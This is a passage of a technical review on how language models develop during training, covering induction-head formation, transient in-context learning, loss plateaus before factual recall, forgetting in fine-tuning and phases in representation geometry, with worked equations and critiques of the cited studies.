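Each half of the circuit is of little use for this task without the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested how this dependence affects training. Their two-layer attention-only network saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. It had to output that character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

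The researchers then repeated the training using a method they call clamping. At every step, they replaced part of the network's computation with the result a finished circuit would give, and let the rest learn.

| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Attention to the previous token and copying its identity | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
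| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Both of the two preceding rows | Nearly smooth |
| Everything except copying the label to the output | Smooth |

They conclude that three subcircuits have to form. One marks each token with the token before it, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had largely overlooked the copying. Each subcircuit forms fairly smoothly when the other two are in place.

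A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this can produce a sudden drop. Let three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the strengths of the subcircuits, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$, which is tiny while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all three start at 0.1, they develop as follows:

| Time | Each of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Product $abc$ |
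|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

More than four-fifths of the time passes before the product reaches 0.125, and it then rises quickly to 0.729. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 from the start, $a$ reaches 0.729 after 1.2 units of time, with no plateau. The subcircuits can therefore strengthen continuously even though the loss drops suddenly.

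Clamping also showed that making the task harder with more characters delayed the drop by slowing only the matching, while adding more labels delayed it by slowing only the copying.

The experiments also show that removing a head to judge its importance can mislead. The network achieved 98 per cent accuracy when its strongest induction head was the only active head in its layer. Removing that head also left accuracy at about 98 per cent, because the weaker heads together could replace it. A network trained with only one active head in that layer still learned the task, but more slowly.

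### What sets the timing in language models

Natural text doesn't force a model to copy from its context, so it is less obvious when induction heads should form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 50 to 350 million weights and varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). They also examined existing models with up to 7 billion weights. The number of updates before induction heads began to form was approximately

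$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. But the larger batch needs more text, about 407 million tokens rather than 46 million.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the factor $BC$, the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every model would show a strong correlation. More convincingly, the results hardly changed between random seeds in the six configurations trained three times.

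Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and varied two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier A from a pair A B, and reliability is how often B then follows again. From their fitted curve, we can calculate the reliability at which the strongest head reaches half of the maximum attention score:

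$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form when 10 per cent of tokens repeat an earlier A, B has to follow A about 37 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of tokens repeat an earlier A, B has to follow about 89 per cent of the time. How reliably B follows A matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when 10 per cent of tokens repeated an earlier A and B followed 50 per cent of the time, but not when 50 per cent repeated an earlier A and B followed 10 per cent of the time, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs.

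Repetition alone wasn't enough to produce heads that copy earlier patterns. In models trained on another set of artificial texts, where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, no head reached a high attention score even with many reliable repetitions. Other measures showed partial copying in some of these models.

Forming induction heads earlier isn't always better. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Larger batches raised the loss again, probably because the model was updated fewer times.

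### When in-context learning fades

In some small networks, in-context learning appears and later disappears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They used a similar character task but gave each of 12,800 characters a permanent label, so the network could copy the label from the context or remember it.

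The researchers tested which strategy the network used by swapping the two labels in the context. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25, but the test pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When X appears again, a network that copies from the context answers 25, and one that relies on memory answers 24. Early in training, the network followed the context. Later it gave the remembered label, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. They call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

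Most of the change took place in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads changed little and continued to attend to a label and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the second layer of checkpoints from after the initial plateau with the one from the end of training, the network behaved almost as before. Freezing the first layer at any checkpoint stopped further changes in strategy.

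The strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second. Sharing the second layer can help in-context learning form. When the data allowed only in-context learning, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers supplied the second layer from the finished network.

That layer had already contributed to in-context learning, which might explain why it helped. To test this, the researchers took second layers from a network whose data allowed only the hybrid strategy. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still enabled in-context learning, while earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies no longer produced in-context learning.

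They summarise the interaction in a loss with four vectors, where stars mark the target values:

$$L = \big(\|a^*b^*c^* - abc\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*b^*c^* - dbc\|^2 + \alpha\,\|ad\|^2$$

Here $a$ stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, $d$ for that layer's role in the hybrid strategy, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared second layer. Either strategy can reduce the loss, but with $\mu > 0$ only the hybrid can bring it to zero. The last term penalises using both strategies at once. In a simulation, $d$ had 160 numbers and $a$ had 20, so $d$ took longer to learn. In-context learning formed first, then faded as $d$ approached its target.

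The model doesn't explain why the hybrid strategy is better in the long run, because $\mu$ builds that advantage in. Singh and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from variation among the drawings. Each character had 20 versions, so in-context learning had to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid strategy only had to link each drawing to a fixed label. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted when they made this change in a 12-layer transformer, although it had only partly faded in the comparison run.

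This is good evidence for the explanation in character tasks, but it doesn't show that language models lose in-context learning. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the difference in loss stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, possibly because new texts keep introducing names and phrases that a model can't have memorised.

### Heads that take on a more abstract role

Individual heads can still change function while a language model's overall in-context learning stays constant. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. In "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for example, the task is to give the opposite.

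To find these heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted this average while the model processed prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A large rise means the head's output conveys the task even when the examples don't.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads were strong induction heads first, and lost that behaviour as the new one developed. Heads that ended training as induction heads had not shown function-vector behaviour earlier.

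The two kinds of head also affected different measures of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights by replacing each head's output with its average. In models with more than 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as disabling random heads did. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it much more.

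On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads can therefore help predict ordinary text without being the main mechanism for following examples in a prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more abstract role of function-vector heads. They also consider whether these heads still do induction alongside other things, which would lower their induction scores. They argue against this because disabling function-vector heads still had an effect when the experiment spared the top 2 per cent of induction heads. But a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so many of the disabled heads may still have done some copying.

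Induction heads may also contribute early in training, since accuracy on the example tasks began to rise when they appeared, long before function-vector heads formed. Disabling induction heads in those early checkpoints would show whether they caused the first gains. Testing whether function-vector heads need induction to develop first would require suppressing induction during training, as Yin and Steinhardt propose.

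### Finding stages without knowing the circuit

All these studies relied on tests for particular kinds of heads or strategies. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for changes with a measure that requires no prior knowledge of a circuit, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same predictions.

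The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how many ways there are to change the weights near a solution without raising the loss much. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. In the simplest cases, as $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The general formula has an additional logarithmic factor. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the area a hundredfold, so $\lambda = 1$. For $w_1^4 + w_2^4$, which is flatter near its minimum, the area shrinks only tenfold, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A lower coefficient means that the solution tolerates more changes, and we can think of it as a simpler solution. If $d$ weights all affect the loss in the quadratic way, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and each weight that has no effect lowers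 it by $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. The researchers instead start from a checkpoint $w^*$ and take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull back towards $w^*$. They estimate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the weights visited, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss guides the steps. If many changes are harmless, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

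Hoogland and colleagues used the estimated coefficient to divide training into stages for a two-layer attention-only language model with 3 million weights. They placed a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in each stage.

| Steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
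| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The reason for using plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of $n\ell + \lambda \log n$. Suppose one solution has a loss $\ell$ of 0.5 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.4 and a coefficient of 50. The first is preferred up to about $n = 3{,}230$ examples, and the second after that. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy. The analogy also doesn't readily explain why the coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, a drop that suggests the model became simpler while it was building the circuit.

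The language model's loss did not clearly show the stage boundaries. A second transformer learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context, and its loss clearly showed only two of the four boundaries. In its later stages, this model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of its final normalisation weights fell to zero, and the estimated coefficient dropped sharply. Standard measures of the loss surface's curvature detected only one of the four boundaries.

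The early stages seem fairly reliable, since the first four appeared in all five training runs of the language model, each with a different random seed. The last stage split into more stages in three of those runs, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the split. The boundaries also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat a plateau has to be. Settings that work at the end of training can give diverging estimates earlier.

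A more basic problem is that the theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates were stable when the pull back towards $w^*$ was strong enough, but the researchers have no theoretical explanation for this.

The stages also match the circuits less closely than the table suggests. Attention to previous tokens began to rise in the second stage, when it could already help with common sequences, and the heads that later formed the circuit began to work together in that stage too. The coefficient can show that something is changing, but researchers need other tests to find out what. The word "drives" in the paper's title goes beyond this evidence, and Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work.

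## Why factual recall appears after a plateau

An induction head can complete "Marie" with "Curie" only if the two words have already appeared together in the text. Otherwise, the model must have stored the association in its weights. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of learning in small transformers. The models' loss hardly changed for a long period of training before they learned any facts about individuals.

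### Invented people and a known baseline

The training text consisted of biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and attributes, such as a date and place of birth, and templates turned these into sentences like "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The researchers measured the loss on the tokens that state an attribute, since only these require knowledge of the person to predict.

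In real text, a surname like Zhu makes Shanghai a better guess than Stockholm, so a model can do fairly well without knowing anything about the person. The invented attributes are random and have no connection to the names. A model that knows the templates and the possible values, but no individuals, can do no better than give each value its overall frequency. If attribute $k$ has $M_k$ equally likely values, the average loss over $K$ attributes is

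$$L_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln M_k$$

Suppose birthplace is the only attribute and there are four possible cities. The model gives each a probability of ¼, for a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A second attribute with eight possible values has a loss of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, which raises the average to 1.73. Any loss clearly below $L_0$ means that the model has learned some information about individuals.

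The loss first fell quickly to $L_0$ as the models learned the overall statistics of the text. It stayed there for a long time, then fell again as the models learned which attributes belonged to which person.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar plateau in Pythia models trained on biographies. During the plateau, the models tended to give the same answers to prompts with the same template, which suggests that they relied on the wording and largely ignored the person's name.

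### Transferring attention patterns

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the models spent the plateau building a circuit for recall. In the finished circuit, early attention heads bring information about "James" and "Frida" to the position of "Zhu", which then represents the full name. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers match the name to the person's attributes and add these to the residual stream. When the model continues "is a native of", late attention heads read from the position of "Zhu" and copy the birthplace.

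To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a reference model at different points in training. They trained a new model from random weights but replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy. The new model attended to the same positions as that copy but had to learn everything else, including the facts. It learned faster when the patterns came from later in the reference model's plateau. The reference model's attention had therefore improved during the plateau, while its loss stayed flat.

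The transferred patterns determine where the heads read, but not what they copy or what the feed-forward layers store. The experiment shows that learning where to read takes up part of the plateau, but other parts of the circuit may also develop during that time. In the talk *How does data shape learning?* (2025), Zucchet says the late heads that extract the attribute probably form during this period. Transferring only the late layers' patterns would test this.

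### Why attention is slow to learn

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, propose an explanation based on a much simpler model. It receives $T$ random vectors $x_t$, each with $d$ numbers, and outputs

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

The correct output is $W^* x_T$, so the model must learn to attend only to the last vector and multiply it by the matrix $W^*$. In factual recall, the attention scores $a$ would correspond to the heads that read from the name, and $W$ to the stored facts.

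Attention starts out uniform, so the last vector makes up only $1/T$ of what $W$ receives, and $W$ learns slowly. While $W$ is still close to zero, attending to the right vector hardly improves the output, so the attention scores get almost no training signal. As $W$ improves, better attention starts to pay off, which in turn gives $W$ a clearer input. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is approximately

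$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\big(\varepsilon \sqrt{d}\,T\big)$$

With $d = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, this gives about 7,600 units of time for 256 vectors and 16,600 for 512. A two-layer transformer trained on a more realistic version of the task also had a plateau, but the plateau's length grew faster with $d$ and more slowly with $T$ than the formula predicts. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a plateau occurs than at predicting how long it will last.

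### More people, and uneven attention to them

When Zucchet and colleagues increased the number of people, the plateau lasted longer. If everyone appears equally often, doubling the population halves how often the model sees each person.

This suggested a way to shorten the plateau. A model that sees a few people very often might build the circuit from their biographies and then use it for everyone else. The researchers therefore made the person of rank $r$ appear with probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, but still tested the model on everyone equally. With $\alpha = 0$, everyone appears equally often. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and 64,000 people, the most frequent 1 per cent would account for nearly a quarter of the biographies, and the rarest half for about a fifth.

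Uneven data could speed up learning, although very uneven data would leave too few biographies of the rarest people. Zucchet and colleagues also tried a warm-up, training the model on a small group of people before the full population. They report that this can still shorten the plateau while limiting overfitting.

The simple model also learns faster with uneven data. If the same vector appears in the last position with probability $p$, the plateau shortens by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$, which is 1.8 for $d = 64$ and $p = 0.2$. The model learns the right output for the repeated vector early, which gives attention a useful training signal for all vectors. The advantage is temporary because the model later learns the rarer directions more slowly. In more realistic networks, repetition also led to overfitting.

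Both methods assume that a circuit learned from facts about some people also works for others. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found similar reuse in models that memorised random sequences of 100 bits. When they replaced all the sequences halfway through training, the models memorised the new ones much faster than the first set. In another test, they froze the attention weights of a one-layer model at different points in training and trained only the feed-forward part on new sequences. Attention weights from later in training gave higher accuracy, even though they had never been trained on those sequences. Random bits have no meaning or grammar, so the models must have learned something general about how to memorise.

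### Confident answers about strangers

Once the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who had never appeared in training. In the example with four cities, suppose a model now gives one city a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. For someone absent from the training data, the favoured city will be right only a quarter of the time, so the average loss for such people is 2.29, up from 1.39 during the plateau.

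This probably happens because the circuit has no separate step that checks whether a name is familiar. The feed-forward layers respond to any representation they receive, and a new name's representation will partly resemble some of the stored ones. Training doesn't correct this, because every biography in the training data is about someone whose attributes the model can learn. Documents about people with unknown attributes might train the model not to guess, but these experiments didn't include any.

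### What fine-tuning damages

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned trained models on biographies of new people. The models quickly lost much of their recall of facts about the original people, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced this loss but didn't prevent it.

They locate the damage in the associations stored in the feed-forward layers. Attention patterns remained stable during fine-tuning, as we would expect if the model can use the same circuit to recall facts about the new people. But part of the evidence for feed-forward damage comes from a toy network, so it is less direct than the accuracy results.

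Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly in a one-layer model that could no longer recall the first set of sequences after training on the second. They restored the feed-forward weights from before the switch to the second set but kept the new attention weights. This brought recall of the first set back above chance without further training, so the old feed-forward weights still held information that the new attention could use. Recall was not fully restored for all the sequences, so changes in attention may also have contributed to the forgetting.

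A larger model that fails to recall a fact may still retain part of it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then trained them on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the right answer collapsed, but their ability to judge whether a proposed answer was right declined more gradually and settled at a higher level, so some of the association must have survived.

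The feed-forward account may not apply equally to every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tested several model families by disabling components. In most GPT models, recall dropped most when the early feed-forward layers were disabled, but in most Qwen models the early attention layers were central. Fine-tuning might therefore damage attention more in Qwen models, but nobody has tested this by swapping components.

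### Do real language models have this plateau?

Studies of real checkpoints show that factual recall rises rapidly early in training and then improves slowly. None has found a plateau shared by all facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts, using a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 5,000 steps after that. Accuracy in English reached about 80 per cent by step 50,000, after 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion.

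They conclude that factual knowledge gains little from longer training, but their test favours well-known facts. They counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each fact. Only seven of the English facts that the model recalled had fewer than 108 such documents. Accuracy on rarer facts could keep improving without affecting the test results.

Their evidence that frequency predicts recall is also weaker for English than it looks. A rule that predicted recall for facts appearing in at least 108 documents, and failure for the rest, was right 82 per cent of the time. But the model recalled about 80 per cent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate. The link is clearer when all 12 languages are combined, although English facts may be both more frequent and, for other reasons, easier for the model to recall.

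Accuracy also improves at different times for different kinds of facts. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-7B first reached 80 per cent accuracy at step 25,000 on facts about places, such as capitals, but not until step 70,000 on facts whose answer is a person's name, such as the director of a film. By about step 65,000, the right name was usually among the model's ten most likely answers, so part of the remaining improvement came from ranking it first. Their earliest checkpoint came after 20 billion tokens, so they would have missed any plateau before that.

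Hakimi and colleagues also report that attention heads changed roles most during pretraining, while feed-forward layers were more stable. This is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning damages feed-forward memories. The researchers recorded whether a component took part in recall, and a feed-forward layer can keep taking part while the facts stored in it change.

Overall accuracy can rise gradually even if each fact becomes available abruptly, as long as different facts do so at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found many abrupt changes that disappeared when the loss was averaged over all the data, although it did not study facts specifically. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) report that their models, with up to 1 billion weights, both learned and forgot facts throughout training on Wikipedia. Frequent facts were learned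 more often but also forgotten more often, which suggests that steady overall accuracy can hide considerable gains and losses of individual facts.

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text to control how often their models saw each fact. Their small models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. When they trained the same model with less precise arithmetic, its loss on ordinary web text rose by only about 2 per cent, but it needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to recall the same facts. The overall loss is therefore a poor guide to when a model learns rare facts. But Lu and Zhang compared facts with different numbers of exposures mainly at the end of training, which doesn't show whether the models learned each fact suddenly.

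Real models may also pass through a circuit-building plateau too early for these studies to detect. Zucchet suggests that the uneven frequency of facts on the internet helps language models learn factual recall faster. The model would build the circuit early from facts about famous people and places, and would then need only enough exposures to each rarer fact to store it. The rapid rise in OLMo is consistent with this explanation, but also with other mechanisms that learn frequent facts first.

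Pythia's early checkpoints, which are much closer together, would allow a better test. For each fact, we could compare the loss on the answer with the loss on the same answer when the subject is replaced by another of the same kind, such as a different country. The second loss would be a rough no-knowledge baseline for real text. If the two losses stayed equal for a while as attention to the subject's name increased, and then separated, first for frequent facts, real models would be following the same sequence as the small ones.

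## How the geometry of representations changes in pretraining and after

Zucchet and colleagues' transfer experiment showed that a model's attention can improve while its loss stays flat. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that the loss doesn't show, without choosing a circuit or a type of fact in advance. They measured how many directions a model's hidden states spread over. This number fell, rose and fell again during pretraining, while the loss decreased almost steadily.

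### Measuring the spread of hidden states

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each passage. This gives a table $F$ with one row for each of the $M$ passages and one column for each of the $d$ dimensions. If every column averages zero, the covariance matrix is $F^\top F / M$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the hidden states along direction $i$. The first measure, RankMe, is

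$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the variance shares $p_i$. If four directions have equal variance, each share is ¼, the entropy is $\ln 4$ and RankMe is 4. If the variances are 1, ¼, ⅑ and 1/16, the shares are 0.70, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04, and RankMe is 2.4. The hidden states still vary along four directions, but so unevenly that the effective number of directions is between two and three.

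The second measure is the decay rate $\alpha$ in

$$\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

with the eigenvalues in order from largest to smallest. The flat spectrum above has $\alpha = 0$ and the steep one has $\alpha = 2$, so $\alpha$ normally rises when RankMe falls.

Neither measure shows what the directions represent, so two models could have the same spectrum and entirely different features. Both measures describe hidden states, unlike the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely the weights can change.

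### Collapse, expansion and compression

| Phase | RankMe | Decay rate | What accompanies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | falls | rises | Repetitive text, unrelated to the context |
| Expansion | rises two- to threefold | falls | Closer agreement with short word sequences in the training data |
| Compression | falls | rises | Sharp improvement on trivia questions |

Li and colleagues call the second phase "entropy-seeking" and the third "compression-seeking". They identify the phases by where the curves turn, not by fixed token counts. The warm-up is short and coincides with the initial rise in the learning rate from near zero. OLMo-2 7B was still writing repetitive text at step 1,000 of more than 920,000, after about 4 billion of its roughly 4 trillion training tokens. Expansion and compression take up nearly all the rest of training.

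The pattern appeared in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. It also appeared in the intermediate layers and didn't depend on the number, length or source of the passages. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found the same expansion and compression in a model with 254 million weights that they trained on about 100 billion tokens. Its layers switched from one phase to the other at different times.

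The number of phases is less certain. Li and colleagues note that OLMo-2 7B may go through further expansion and compression late in training. In one of their fine-tuning experiments, the 1-billion-weight model had a higher RankMe when it was pretrained for longer, which is hard to reconcile with a single final phase of compression.

### From short sequences to trivia questions

To test what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple counting model. For each token, the counting model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. This stretch was four tokens or shorter in 72 per cent of cases and longer than eight in only 1.3 per cent. Agreement with the counting model therefore measures how closely a language model reproduces the statistics of short sequences.

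In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, agreement increased during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without giving answer choices, rose sharply at about the time agreement levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression.

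Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from short-range statistics to long-range understanding. But TriviaQA isn't a convincing test of long-range understanding, because its questions are short and the main difficulty is knowing the answer. Accuracy could also have risen because the models had finished building a recall circuit and had seen more facts often enough to store them. Pythia's induction heads form so early in training that the models could probably use distant text in at least one way well before compression began. A better test would track the loss on words that are predictable only from much earlier sentences.

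Another problem with the correlations between geometry and SciQ accuracy is that they depend on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Across each model's checkpoints, higher accuracy went with lower RankMe, with correlations from −0.62 to −0.89. But both rose during expansion, so the overall correlation can't mean that lower RankMe is always better.

### Rare tokens and too few dimensions

Li and colleagues trace the phases to two conditions that hold in nearly all language models. Some tokens are far more frequent than others, and the hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. To study these conditions, they trained a model without attention or non-linear functions on cross-entropy loss. One matrix maps each input to a hidden state, and another, $W$, maps the hidden state to logits.

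Let $F$ again contain one hidden state per row. Let $A$ contain the model's errors, meaning the probability it gives each token, minus 1 for the correct one. With a learning rate of $\eta$, gradient descent changes the two matrices at the rates

$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A$$

It follows that $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ always change by the same amount. If they start out equal they stay equal, so the hidden states and output weights share the same directions, with the same strength $s_i$ along each. This strength changes at the rate

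$$\dot s_i = \eta\, g_i\, s_i$$

where $g_i$ measures how much strengthening direction $i$ would reduce the current errors. Frequent tokens contribute more errors to $A$, so the model learns them first. Directions that are already strong also grow faster in absolute terms.

In a simulation with a few tokens, the frequent ones separated first, while the directions of $F$ and $W$ lined up. Both directions then grew and RankMe rose. The rare tokens separated last, but there weren't enough dimensions to give them their own directions, so the model reused existing ones. After about 200 steps, the strongest direction grew faster than the second, and RankMe fell.

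When Li and colleagues made all the tokens equally frequent, or gave the hidden state three dimensions for four tokens, the compression phase disappeared and RankMe kept rising. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the compression phase. These controls suggest that compression in this small model needs both unequal token frequencies and a hidden state with fewer than three dimensions. The warm-up phase remained when either condition was missing, so the controls don't explain it.

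The growth formula isn't enough to produce compression either, because RankMe falls only if the dominant directions also have the larger $g_i$. If $g_i$ were the same for every direction, strengths of 2 and 1 might grow to 20 and 10, but the shares of variance and RankMe would stay the same. The dominant directions did have the larger $g_i$ in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Li and colleagues ran the controls only in the small model, so we don't know whether a transformer would skip compression if trained on artificial text with equally frequent tokens.

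### Could the learning rate produce the phases?

In the real models, the first collapse happens while the learning rate is rising and the later compression happens while it is falling, so the learning rate schedule could be responsible for both. The small model's equations use a fixed learning rate, which suggests that compression doesn't require a changing one, but a schedule could still determine the timing or size of the compression in a language model.

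*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) provides evidence about the first collapse by comparing two models trained on time series, one that started from random weights and one that had already learned language. The random model's hidden states were at first spread almost evenly over all directions, then collapsed in nearly every layer and later expanded. The language model seemed to skip the collapse. Its early and late layers lost effective dimensions while its middle layers gained some. If both runs used the same learning-rate schedule, the increase in the learning rate can't cause the collapse by itself, and the random start must matter too.

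The best evidence about the end of training comes from Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 models with 4 million to 75 million weights, excluding embeddings, and varied one training setting at a time. Their main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. It has the same formula as RankMe but uses singular values, whose squares correspond to the eigenvalues above. This gives higher scores, so the steep spectrum would score 3.5 instead of 2.4.

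Models whose learning rate fell only to 10 per cent of its peak ended with a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix, and a worse loss, than those whose rate fell to 1 per cent or zero. Changing the peak itself had little effect on the rank. The schedule can therefore influence geometry, but the changes were small and were not in the hidden states. To test the compression phase directly, we would keep the learning rate constant after the initial increase and see whether RankMe still started to fall.

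### A few very large directions

RankMe is sensitive to directions with exceptionally large variance. If hidden states vary equally along 100 directions, RankMe is 100. Adding one direction with 100 times the variance of each of the others lowers it to 20, and adding one with 900 times the variance instead lowers it to 2.2, even though the original 100 directions haven't changed. Kulkarni and colleagues cite earlier work on such "rogue dimensions", which can dominate measures of how evenly vectors point in different directions.

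A coordinate that is huge but constant doesn't cause this problem, because subtracting the average removes it. The decay rate should be less sensitive to one outlier, since it describes the slope of many eigenvalues. Both measures show the phases, so a single large direction probably doesn't explain them, but a few dozen could.

Li and colleagues removed the directions with the most variance from six models and tested the models on SciQ. Removing the top 10 or the top 50 changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Keeping only the top 50 reduced accuracy to 31 to 33 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. They conclude that useful information extends across the whole spectrum, so they prefer measures that include all of it.

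The result also makes compression harder to interpret. During compression, variance becomes concentrated in the dominant directions, yet the finished models hardly need the top 50 directions to answer these questions. RankMe could fall because those directions grow, while the directions that matter for the task don't change. Recomputing RankMe at every checkpoint without the top 50 would show whether the rest of the spectrum also contracts.

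### Changing the geometry

Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. A causal test would change the geometry and check whether the model's abilities also change, but in practice it is hard to change only the geometry.

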